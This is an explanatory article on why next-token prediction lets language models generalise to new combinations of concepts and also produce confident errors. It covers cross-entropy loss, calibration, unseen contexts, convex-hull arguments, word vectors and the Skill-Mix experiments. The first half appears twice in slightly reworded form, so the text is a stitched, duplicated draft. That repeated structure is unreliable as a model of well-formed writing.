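# Why next-token prediction generalises to new concepts and also produces confident errors

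## What does next-token prediction train a model to do, and what counts as new?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, called tokens. Developers train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gives high probability to each next token, given the text before it. This procedure is called next-token prediction, and it is the first stage in making nearly every modern chatbot. The resulting models can write sentences, combine ideas and apply definitions that never appeared in their training text. They also hallucinate, which means they present fluent, plausible but false statements as fact. Both behaviours come from the same training objective.

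### Tokens and the loss

Before training, software splits all text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mention that a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. That may help explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when they asked it ten times how many Ds the word contains.

Taking a text one token at a time loses nothing. By the chain rule of probability,

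P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

where the bar means "given". If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, it gives the whole text 0.09. A model with the right probabilities for every next token would therefore have the right probabilities for whole essays and proofs as well, so the label "autocomplete" tells us little about what such a model can or cannot do.

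Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is 0.105. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.303, about 22 times as much, and at 0.01 it is 4.605. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

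Some of this cost is unavoidable, because writers have choices. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, use the opening "The food was", which "delicious", "expensive" or "bland" could follow. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that writers continue with "delicious" 70% of the time and "bland" the other 30%. Here is the expected loss for three possible models:

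| Model's probabilities (delicious / bland) | Expected loss | Entropy of the text | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |

The pattern holds in general. Write p for the true next-token probabilities and q for the model's. Then

expected loss = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q).

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the text, which depends only on the writers. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So the loss pushes a model towards the frequencies in the text and away from extra confidence. The 0.9 / 0.1 model gives the likelier word a higher probability than its frequency in the text, and it scores worst of the three.

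Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, say that a model's misunderstandings show up in the divergence, which they call excess entropy. In their example, a classic sentence, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". If a model splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators, it has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. All of that is excess entropy, because human readers have no doubt who feared violence. Arora and Goyal also apply this idea to a well-known fitted formula for how loss falls as models grow. The formula has a constant of 1.61, which they take as the entropy of language (its value depends on how the text is cut into tokens), plus terms that roughly halve when model and data both grow tenfold. The part of the loss that reflects mistakes can therefore halve while the total barely changes.

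We can't compute that split from the corpus because it requires the true probabilities. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss that any of its models reached, about 0.71 bits per byte, as a stand-in for the entropy, though the true entropy could be lower.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities given to answers and how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. Someone can be calibrated without knowing the answer, for example by giving every date a 1-in-365 chance of being a stranger's birthday. Next-token training favours calibration, for the reason shown in the table. A base model is a model that has had only this training, on a large corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using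 chosen examples, human preferences or rewards, and its objectives differ from the loss above. Results from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint show that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and visibly less so after reinforcement learning. So what the loss implies for a base model may not hold for the assistant that people use.

### Contexts that the training text never contains

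The loss is an average over the contexts that occur in the training text, a context being the string of tokens before the one to predict. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, makes this explicit by grouping identical contexts together:

loss = Σ f(c) × (average cost of the tokens that follow context c),

where f(c) is the share of training positions at which context c occurs. Training then works by repeated small corrections. For each context, the correction to the model's raw scores is in proportion to f(c) × (q − p), as Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, write it. With the same mismatch between model and data, a context that occurs a thousand times as often pulls a thousand times as hard. A context that never occurs has f(c) = 0 and exerts no pull at all. Saunshi and colleagues state the matching fact about the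 end point: the best possible model has uniquely determined probabilities only for contexts that have some chance of occurring in the corpus.

A language model must output a prediction for every context. In its last step, the softmax, the network exponentiates its score for each token in the vocabulary and divides each result by their total, so every token gets a probability above zero and the probabilities sum to one. The model has no separate output to signal that nothing similar was in the training data. It can write "I don't know", but it generates those words from the same token probabilities as any other text.

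Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show that models with the same test loss can behave very differently on prompts that have zero probability in the language they were trained on. They trained a small transformer, the standard language-model architecture, on strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s. They then gave it prompts such as *abaa*, which break the order rule, and checked whether its completions still evened out the number of *a*s and *b*s. They did in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with none for an untrained network. Two more models, one with an added training term on helpful examples and the other with a term on misleading ones, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on the same prompts. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training algorithm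 to arrive at some solutions and not others.

This toy language gives some strings a probability of exactly zero, whereas in real text almost any string has a tiny chance of appearing. The point is therefore weaker for real text, but it still holds. For one idealised kind of training data, Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can come as close as you like to the true distribution and still be unable to learn a task from examples in its prompt, because long prompts of that kind carry so little weight in the average.

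Contexts that never appeared in the training text are the normal case. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for sequences from human writing that postdated it. Only 5% of two-token sequences were new, but 98% of ten-token sequences and all hundred-token sequences were. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) took each point in a held-out document and looked for the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurred somewhere in 360 billion tokens of training text. The median run was six tokens. When they predicted the next token purely by counting what had followed that run in the training text, they were right 47% of the time. That is respectable for counting, but the method ignores everything earlier in the document.

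A table of counts gives no prediction for a full context it has never recorded, but a neural network does because it uses the same weights for every context. Correcting the network's output for one context also changes its output for many others, including contexts absent from training. This indirect effect may carry over something true, or it may produce a confident but unsupported answer.

### Kinds of novelty

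If nearly every context is a string the model has not seen before, calling a context "new" explains very little. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, identified six main types of generalisation in the literature, including compositional, cross-lingual and cross-task. To explain why a model succeeds or makes errors, it is more useful to ask what was missing from the training text.

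Sometimes only the sentence is missing from the training data. "The ferry was late, so Priya fed her sandwich to two indignant gulls" has probably never appeared before, but its words, grammar and subject are all ordinary.

The training data may instead contain every part of a combination but not the combination itself, such as a limerick about tax law that contains a valid syllogism. Arora and Goyal argue by counting that this must be common. If language draws on tens of thousands of elementary skills, even 10,000 of them yield about 400 trillion different sets of four, while the corpora that Liu and colleagues indexed total 5 trillion tokens. No corpus of that size can contain every set, so a model that is competent on a fair share of them must have learned some without an example.

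A prompt can also define a concept that no document mentions. For example, a user might define a number as "torvid" if its digits add up to seven, then ask whether 304 is torvid. The word has no meaning outside the prompt, but the model only needs to apply the definition given there.

A model can't work out an unseen fact such as a person's birthday from the other things it has learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The birthday may have been absent from the training data or merely rare, but either way the model could not have derived it from grammar, arithmetic or other people's birthdays.

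Finally, the task or the period can change. Adding a multiple-choice question about who feared violence to the councilmen sentence changes the task, and Arora and Goyal assume the training corpus lacks this format. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events from different years. Accuracy was fairly steady for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for 2023 to 2025, consistent with when the models' training data ended. Besides missing newer facts, models also face changes in language itself. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared models across training and test years and found that prediction worsened as the gap between those years grew, and worsened faster when the test text was newer than the training text.

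Real requests mix these kinds, and the training data of a commercial model is usually too large or too secret for anyone to tell which is which. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that truly out-of-distribution data (data absent from the training distribution or very rare in it) is hard to define for such models. The researchers therefore trained a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then added mistakes. Much of the strongest evidence on generalisation comes from small experiments like this, where researchers decide what the model has seen.

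### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" is a poor test

A common view is that neural networks interpolate well between their training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. The usual definition of these terms uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If the data points were nails in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point counts as interpolation if it is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

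The picture is misleading when there are many dimensions. A point lies outside the hull if it is farther out than every data point in even one direction, and in high dimensions there are many directions in which this can happen. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of data points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. Language models commonly represent each context with thousands of numbers, and at d = 4,096 the threshold has more than 600 digits.

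Real data behaves similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained image network's internal representations of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and kept a few of the 512 dimensions at random. The share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images was 90% with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Image classifiers of the time were nonetheless very accurate on test images. If almost every input is extrapolation, including those a model handles well, we can't use that label to tell the model's successes from its failures.

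In another of their examples, each corner of a cube lies outside the convex hull of the other corners, in any number of dimensions. If each dimension stands for a yes-or-no feature of a text, such as whether it rhymes or whether it concerns tax law, then 12 features give 4,096 combinations. A model that had seen 4,095 of them would still be "extrapolating" on the last, even though it had already seen every individual feature value.

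Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the many dimensions are only apparent. He compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 numbers to 8 or even 4 with no real loss of accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, each for its own space. I think this supports the hull criterion less than it seems to, because Bonnasse-Gahot also found that hull membership was not the relevant criterion even in the compressed space, where closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better.

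## What does next-token prediction train a model to do, and what counts as new?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, called tokens. Developers train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting its weights (the network's internal numbers) so that it gives high probability to each next token, given the text before it. This is next-token prediction, the first stage in making nearly every modern chatbot. The resulting models can write sentences, combine ideas and apply definitions that their training text never contained. They also hallucinate, meaning they present fluent, plausible falsehoods as fact. Both behaviours come from the same training objective, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

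### Tokens and the loss

Before training, software splits all text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) mention that a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. This may help explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when they asked it ten times how many Ds the word contains.

Taking a text one token at a time loses nothing. By the chain rule of probability,

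P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

where the bar means "given". If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, it gives the whole text 0.09. A model with the right probabilities for every next token would therefore have the right probabilities for whole essays and proofs as well, so the label "autocomplete" tells us little about what such a model can or cannot do.

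Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss over all positions. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 on the true token gives a loss of 0.105. A probability of 0.1 gives 2.303, about 22 times as much, and 0.01 gives 4.605. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

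Some of this cost is unavoidable, because writers have choices. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, use the opening "The food was", which "delicious", "expensive" or "bland" could follow. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that writers continue with "delicious" 70% of the time and "bland" the other 30%. Here is the expected loss for three possible models:

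| Model's probabilities (delicious / bland) | Expected loss | Entropy of the text | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |

The pattern holds in general. Write p for the true next-token probabilities and q for the model's. Then

expected loss = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q).

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the text, which depends only on the writers. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So the loss pushes a model to match the frequencies in the text and penalises extra confidence. The 0.9 / 0.1 model gives the more likely word a higher probability than its frequency in the text, and it scores worst of the three.

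Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that a model's misunderstandings show up in the divergence, which they call excess entropy. Their example is a classic sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Human readers have no doubt who feared violence, so a model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, all of it excess entropy. They interpret a well-known fitted formula for how loss falls as models grow in the same way. The formula has a constant of 1.61, which they take as the entropy of language (its value depends on how the text is cut into tokens), plus terms that roughly halve when model and data both grow tenfold. The part of the loss that reflects mistakes can therefore halve while the total barely changes.

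Nobody can calculate that split from the corpus, because it requires the true probabilities. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss that any of its models reached, about 0.71 bits per byte, as a stand-in for the entropy. The true entropy could be lower.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities given to answers and how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative, as when someone gives every date a 1-in-365 chance of being a stranger's birthday. Next-token training favours calibration, for the reason shown in the table. A model that has had only this training, on a large corpus, is called a base model. It usually then goes through post-training, which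 uses chosen examples, human preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant, and whose objectives can differ from the loss above. Results from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reprint show that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning. What the loss implies for a base model may therefore not hold for the assistant that people use.

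### Contexts that the training text never contains

The loss is an average over the contexts that occur in the training text, a context being the string of tokens before the one to predict. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, makes this explicit by grouping identical contexts together:

loss = Σ f(c) × (average cost of the tokens that follow context c),

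where f(c) is the share of training positions at which context c occurs. Training then proceeds by many small corrections. The gradient, which sets the correction to the model's raw scores for a context, equals f(c) × (q − p), as Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, write it. With the same mismatch between model and data, a context that occurs a thousand times as often pulls a thousand times as hard. A context that never occurs has f(c) = 0 and exerts no pull at all. Saunshi and colleagues state the matching fact about the end point: the loss has a unique best answer only for contexts that have some chance of occurring in the corpus.

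The model must still assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, however unfamiliar the context. Its last step, the softmax, exponentiates each token's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so every probability is above zero and together they sum to one. The model has no separate output for "nothing like this was in the data". It can write "I don't know", but it generates those words from the same token probabilities as any other text.

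Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that reaching the minimal test loss does not determine how a model completes prompts that have zero probability in its training language. They trained a small transformer, the standard language-model architecture, on strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s, then gave it prompts such as *abaa*, which break the order rule. Averaged over 20 training runs, 43.7% of the completed strings had equal numbers of the two letters, compared with zero for an untrained network. Two more models, one with an added training term on helpful examples and the other with a term on misleading ones, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on the same prompts. The researchers credit the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions and not others.

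Some strings in this toy language have probability exactly zero, while in real text almost any string has some tiny chance of appearing, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. For one idealised kind of training data, Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can match the true distribution arbitrarily closely and still be unable to learn a task from examples in its prompt, because long prompts of that kind contribute so little to the average.

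Most contexts are also unseen. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for sequences from human writing that postdated it. Only 5% of two-token sequences were new, compared with 98% of ten-token sequences and practically all hundred-token sequences. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, took each point in a held-out document and found the longest run of tokens leading up to it that also occurred in 360 billion tokens of training text. The median run was six tokens. They predicted the next token by counting what had followed that run in the training text, and were right 47% of the time, but this method ignores everything in the document before the run.

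Unlike a table of next-token counts for each full context, a neural network can make predictions for contexts it has never seen, because it uses the same weights for every context. Correcting its prediction for one context changes those weights, which indirectly changes its predictions for many others, including unseen ones. This may carry over a pattern that holds in the new context, or it may produce a confident answer that the training data doesn't support.

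### Kinds of novelty

If nearly every context is new as a string, calling a context new explains very little. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, found six main types of generalisation in the literature, including compositional, cross-lingual and cross-task. To explain a model's successes and errors, it is more useful to ask exactly what the training text left out.

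Sometimes only the sentence itself is missing from the training data. "The ferry was late, so Priya fed her sandwich to two indignant gulls" has probably never appeared before, but its words, grammar and subject are all ordinary.

The training data may instead have lacked a combination of skills while containing each skill separately. An example is a limerick about tax law that contains a valid syllogism. Arora and Goyal argue by counting that such gaps must be common. Language may draw on tens of thousands of elementary skills, and even 10,000 would form about 400 trillion different sets of four. The combined corpora that Liu and colleagues indexed came to 5 trillion tokens. A corpus of that size can't contain every set, so a model that is competent on a reasonable fraction of them must have learned some without an example.

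A prompt can also define a concept that no document mentions. For example, a user might define a number as "torvid" if its digits add up to seven, then ask whether 304 is torvid. The model only needs to apply the definition in the prompt.

An unseen fact is harder to get right because the model has nothing to derive it from. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The birthday may have been absent from the training data or merely rare, but either way, grammar, arithmetic and other people's birthdays would not help the model work it out.

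Finally, the task or the period can change. The task changes when someone adds a multiple-choice question about who feared violence to the councilmen sentence, a format that Arora and Goyal assume is absent from the training corpus. *TiEBe* (2025) tested the effect of a change in period by asking models about notable world events. Accuracy was fairly steady for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for 2023 to 2025, in line with the dates at which the models' training data ended. Language also changes over time, so missing facts are only part of the problem. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that prediction worsened as the gap between training and test years grew, and that it worsened faster when the test text was later than the training text.

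Real requests mix these kinds, and a commercial model's training data is usually too large or too secret for anyone to tell them apart. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data (data absent from the training distribution or very rare in it) is hard to define for such models. The study therefore trained a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then tested it on stories with mistakes added. In small experiments like this, researchers choose the training data, so they know what is new to the model.

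### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" is a poor test

A common view is that neural networks interpolate well between their training examples but extrapolate badly. The distinction is usually defined using the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, using non-negative weights that add up to one. If the points were nails in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Handling a new point counts as interpolation if the point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

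The picture is misleading in high dimensions. A point lies outside the hull if it is farther out than every data point in even one direction, and there are a great many directions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of data points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. Language models commonly represent each context with thousands of numbers, and at d = 4,096 the threshold has more than 600 digits.

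Real data behaves similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained image network's internal representations of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and kept a few of the 512 dimensions at random. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but this dropped to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30. Yet image classifiers at the time were very accurate on test images. If almost every input is extrapolation, including the ones a model handles well, then labelling an input as extrapolation doesn't help distinguish the model's successes from its failures.

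Another of their examples is a cube in any number of dimensions, where each corner lies outside the hull of all the other corners. Suppose each dimension stands for a yes-or-no feature of a text, such as whether it rhymes or whether it concerns tax law. With 12 such features there are 4,096 combinations, and a model trained on 4,095 of them would still be "extrapolating" on the last, even though every single feature value was familiar.

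Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the many dimensions are only apparent. In small image classifiers, the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer could be reduced to 8 or even 4 with almost no loss of accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training examples. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, each for its own space. This supports calling what the networks do "interpolation" more than it supports using the hull to define it, because Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did.

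The hull test is still in use. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) predicts that language models will "fail catastrophically" on tasks whose parameters lie outside the hull of the training examples. That may be sensible caution for numerical data with a few measured quantities, but as a general rule for language it would imply failure on nearly every task.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) offers a measure that fits the problem better. It measures how much models that match the training distribution perfectly can still differ on a text at a given distance from anything in that distribution. At distance zero they cannot differ. Farther out, the possible difference depends on the class of models and can be large. For example, the three models trained on *a*s and *b*s had the same test loss but differed on *abaa*.

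## Why does predicting text lead a model to learn reusable parts?

Nearly every passage a model is given is new to it, so it must base its predictions on parts smaller than the whole passage. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) showed how training a network to predict the next word can produce such parts. The network was tiny by current standards, but large language models still use its central idea of giving each word a list of numbers and using that same list wherever the word appears.

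### From tables of words to shared vectors

The standard language model of the time was a table of how often each word had followed each pair of preceding words. For a new pair, it fell back on the last word alone or on overall word frequencies. Because the table treated words as unrelated symbols, counts from "The cat is walking in the bedroom" barely helped it predict "A dog was running in a room", although the two sentences have the same grammar and similar meanings. Longer sequences make this worse, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words can form 10^50 different ten-word sequences.

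Bengio and colleagues gave each word a vector of 30 to 100 numbers, which started out random. Training then repeated these steps at every position in the text:

1. The network looks up the vectors of the preceding words and computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
2. It compares these with the word that came next. The correction to that word's score is 1 − q, where q is the probability the network gave it. Every other word's score gets a correction of −q, using its own probability.
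3. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input, converts these into corrections for the network's inner weights and for the vectors of the preceding words.
4. All of these numbers move a small step in the direction that makes the true next word more probable. The vectors of words outside the context stay as they were.

A toy network with two numbers per word shows why this makes "cat" and "dog" alike. To score a possible next word, it multiplies that word's output weights by the matching numbers in the preceding word's vector and adds the results. Let the output weights be (1, 0) for "slept", (0, 1) for "barked" and (0, −1) for "purred". Both animals start at (0, 0), so each verb begins with a probability of one third. In the training text "slept" follows each animal 80% of the time. The rest of the time, cats purr and dogs bark. The average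 correction to an animal's vector is

Σ (p − q) × (output weights of the verb),

where p is the verb's true frequency after that animal. One full step moves "cat" to (0.47, −0.20) and "dog" to (0.47, 0.20). The first number now holds what the two words have in common, and the second holds the difference.

Suppose the text contains "the cat dozed", and "dozed" starts with output weights of zero. The correction moves those weights in the direction of the "cat" vector. This raises the score of "dozed" after "cat", and also raises it after "dog" by 69% as much, although "dog" and "dozed" have never appeared together in the text. The network would make the same transfer if the new verb were "meowed", and only text about dogs could correct the mistake.

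The effect multiplies across a full sentence. If each of six slots has two interchangeable words, training on the sentence about the cat raises the probability of 63 others. Bengio and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 252 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 252 equally likely words. After training on 800,000 words of varied English, their selected network scored 252 on new text, against 312 for the best table. On 14 million words of news, the gap was smaller, at 109 against 117. Both network scores came from averaging the network's predictions with those of a simple table, which always helped because the two made mistakes in different places. The best network without averaging scored 268 on the smaller corpus.

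The researchers also tried fixed word vectors, which they calculated beforehand from counts of which words occur near each other, but these failed. In their experiments, the vectors worked when training adjusted them to reduce the prediction loss.

### The counting argument

The same pressure applies to parts larger than words, such as rhyming, resolving a pronoun or drawing a syllogism. Suppose text draws on 1,000 such skills, which form about 41 billion sets of four. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 15 billion passages of a thousand tokens each. If each passage uses four skills, at least 64% of the sets never occur, but each skill occurs in 60 million passages on average. Corrections add up in proportion to frequency, so weights that serve a skill wherever it occurs get a great deal of training, while the model has no examples of most sets to memorise.

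This conclusion depends on how many skills a passage uses. A passage with ten skills contains 210 sets of four, so 15 billion such passages would have room for every set of four from a thousand skills 76 times over. The argument is safer for larger sets, because a thousand skills form about 2.4 × 10^19 sets of eight, and the same passages could contain at most 675 billion of them. Skills also differ in frequency, so some sets recur often while others never appear.

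Counting can therefore rule out lookup in a model that handles most large sets, but it can't show that any such model exists.

### From falling loss to sets of skills

Arora and Goyal try to derive that competence from the fall in loss as models grow. They picture a graph that links each piece of text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. As an idealisation, they assume each text needs k skills, drawn at random and independently. Multiple-choice questions, like the one about who feared violence, test whether a model understands the text. Competence on a skill is the share of texts needing that skill on which the model answers correctly, and competence on a set of skills is the same share among texts that need all of them.

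Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Those mistakes could in principle all fall on texts that need the same few skills, and nobody knows how a network distributes its errors. Arora and Goyal get round this with a theorem about random graphs that holds for every possible distribution. Let θ be the share of texts with mistakes. At least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate no higher than βθ, provided that

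H(θ) < k × θ × D(βα ‖ α).

H(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and it measures how many ways there are to choose the texts with mistakes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coins with probabilities βα and α. It measures how unlikely random lines from those texts are to concentrate on a small group of skills. When the inequality holds, such concentration is too improbable to happen for any choice of texts.

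If each text uses eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, the inequality guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of about 31% or less. If the model makes mistakes on 5% of texts, the 31% limit falls to about 16%. These bounds are conservative because they count each mistake against every skill in the text.

The result for larger sets of skills follows from joining texts in twos. The better model makes mistakes on 5% of texts, so at most 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each joined text uses 16 skills, which make up eight random pairs. This is the original problem with pairs in place of single skills, so at least 80% of pairs have an error rate of about 31% or less. Halving the errors therefore gives the model the same guarantee on pairs that it previously had on single skills.

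Under their scaling formula, each tenfold growth in model and data roughly halves the excess loss, which doubles the size of the sets of skills on which the model is competent. In their illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is competent on 10,000 single skills. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then be about as competent on sets of eight skills. There are more than 10^27 such sets, so the model could have seen hardly any of them in training.

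Arora and Goyal make some strong assumptions, including that skills mix at random. In real text, tax law turns up with arithmetic far more often than with limericks. They allow for separate clusters of text, such as science and code, but can't predict how quickly the loss falls within each. They also assume that mistakes on the questions closely track the excess loss, though they prove only that some rather artificial questions have this link. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) uses a similar graph to study when learned skills connect into one large network, and relies on a different independence assumption, that skills are learned independently.

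The scaling formula is the theory's most important assumption because it describes loss on text the model has not trained on. The theory therefore assumes that models generalise to new text. It explains how that generalisation must spread across combinations of skills, but not why neural networks generalise at all.

### Testing combinations directly

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on chatbots in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, all with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 uncommon topics such as sewing and duelling. Each prompt gives the chatbot one random topic and k random skills, with a definition and an example of each skill. The chatbot must illustrate all the skills in a passage of at most k − 1 sentences about the topic. One question combined duelling with self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. In its answer, GPT-4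 described a victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". When the researchers tried four-skill questions themselves, they needed more than seven minutes for each.

Here is the share of questions on which models got full marks, with GPT-4 as the grader:

| Model and version of the test | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
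| GPT-4, harsher | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not run |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, original | 28% | 2% | 0% | not run | not run |

The harsher version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the answer mentions by name. All scores count the best of three attempts.

Yu and colleagues argue that GPT-4 must have produced combinations it had never seen. In RedPajama, a public training corpus, they estimate that the remaining skills have an average frequency of at most 1.44% and the topics 0.22%, among at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of appearances for a given topic with five given skills is

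0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7% of these combinations are in the corpus, while GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, more than a third of its successes would be new. For six skills, the figures are 0.1% and 8%, so nearly all of its successes would be new.

The result for five skills would not hold if GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, were twice the size of RedPajama. The result for six would hold even if the corpus were dozens of times larger. Both results assume that skills are independent, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. The grading is also uncertain. LLaMA-2 gave higher marks to its own model family, GPT-4 showed a smaller bias of the same kind, and five human researchers disagreed with each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

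Skill-Mix tests the theory only indirectly, because it measures writing rather than the understanding that Arora and Goyal analyse. The LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights scored 5%, 22% and 28% on pairs of skills, so larger models did better. But they were all trained on the same data, and the predicted doubling requires data and model to grow together. Every model tested had also been through post-training, so the scores can't isolate what next-token prediction contributed.

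In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether weaker models could learn to combine skills from a small amount of extra training. They trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat further on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4, each showing one to three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The test used other kinds, including logic and everyday physics, which the training texts had shown only one at a time. The model's success rate at combining three skills rose from 4% to 37%. Its success rate with four skills, more than any of the extra training texts combined, rose from 1% to 9%, and with five it reached only 2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to combine skills, and note that this goes beyond what Arora and Goyal's theory covers.

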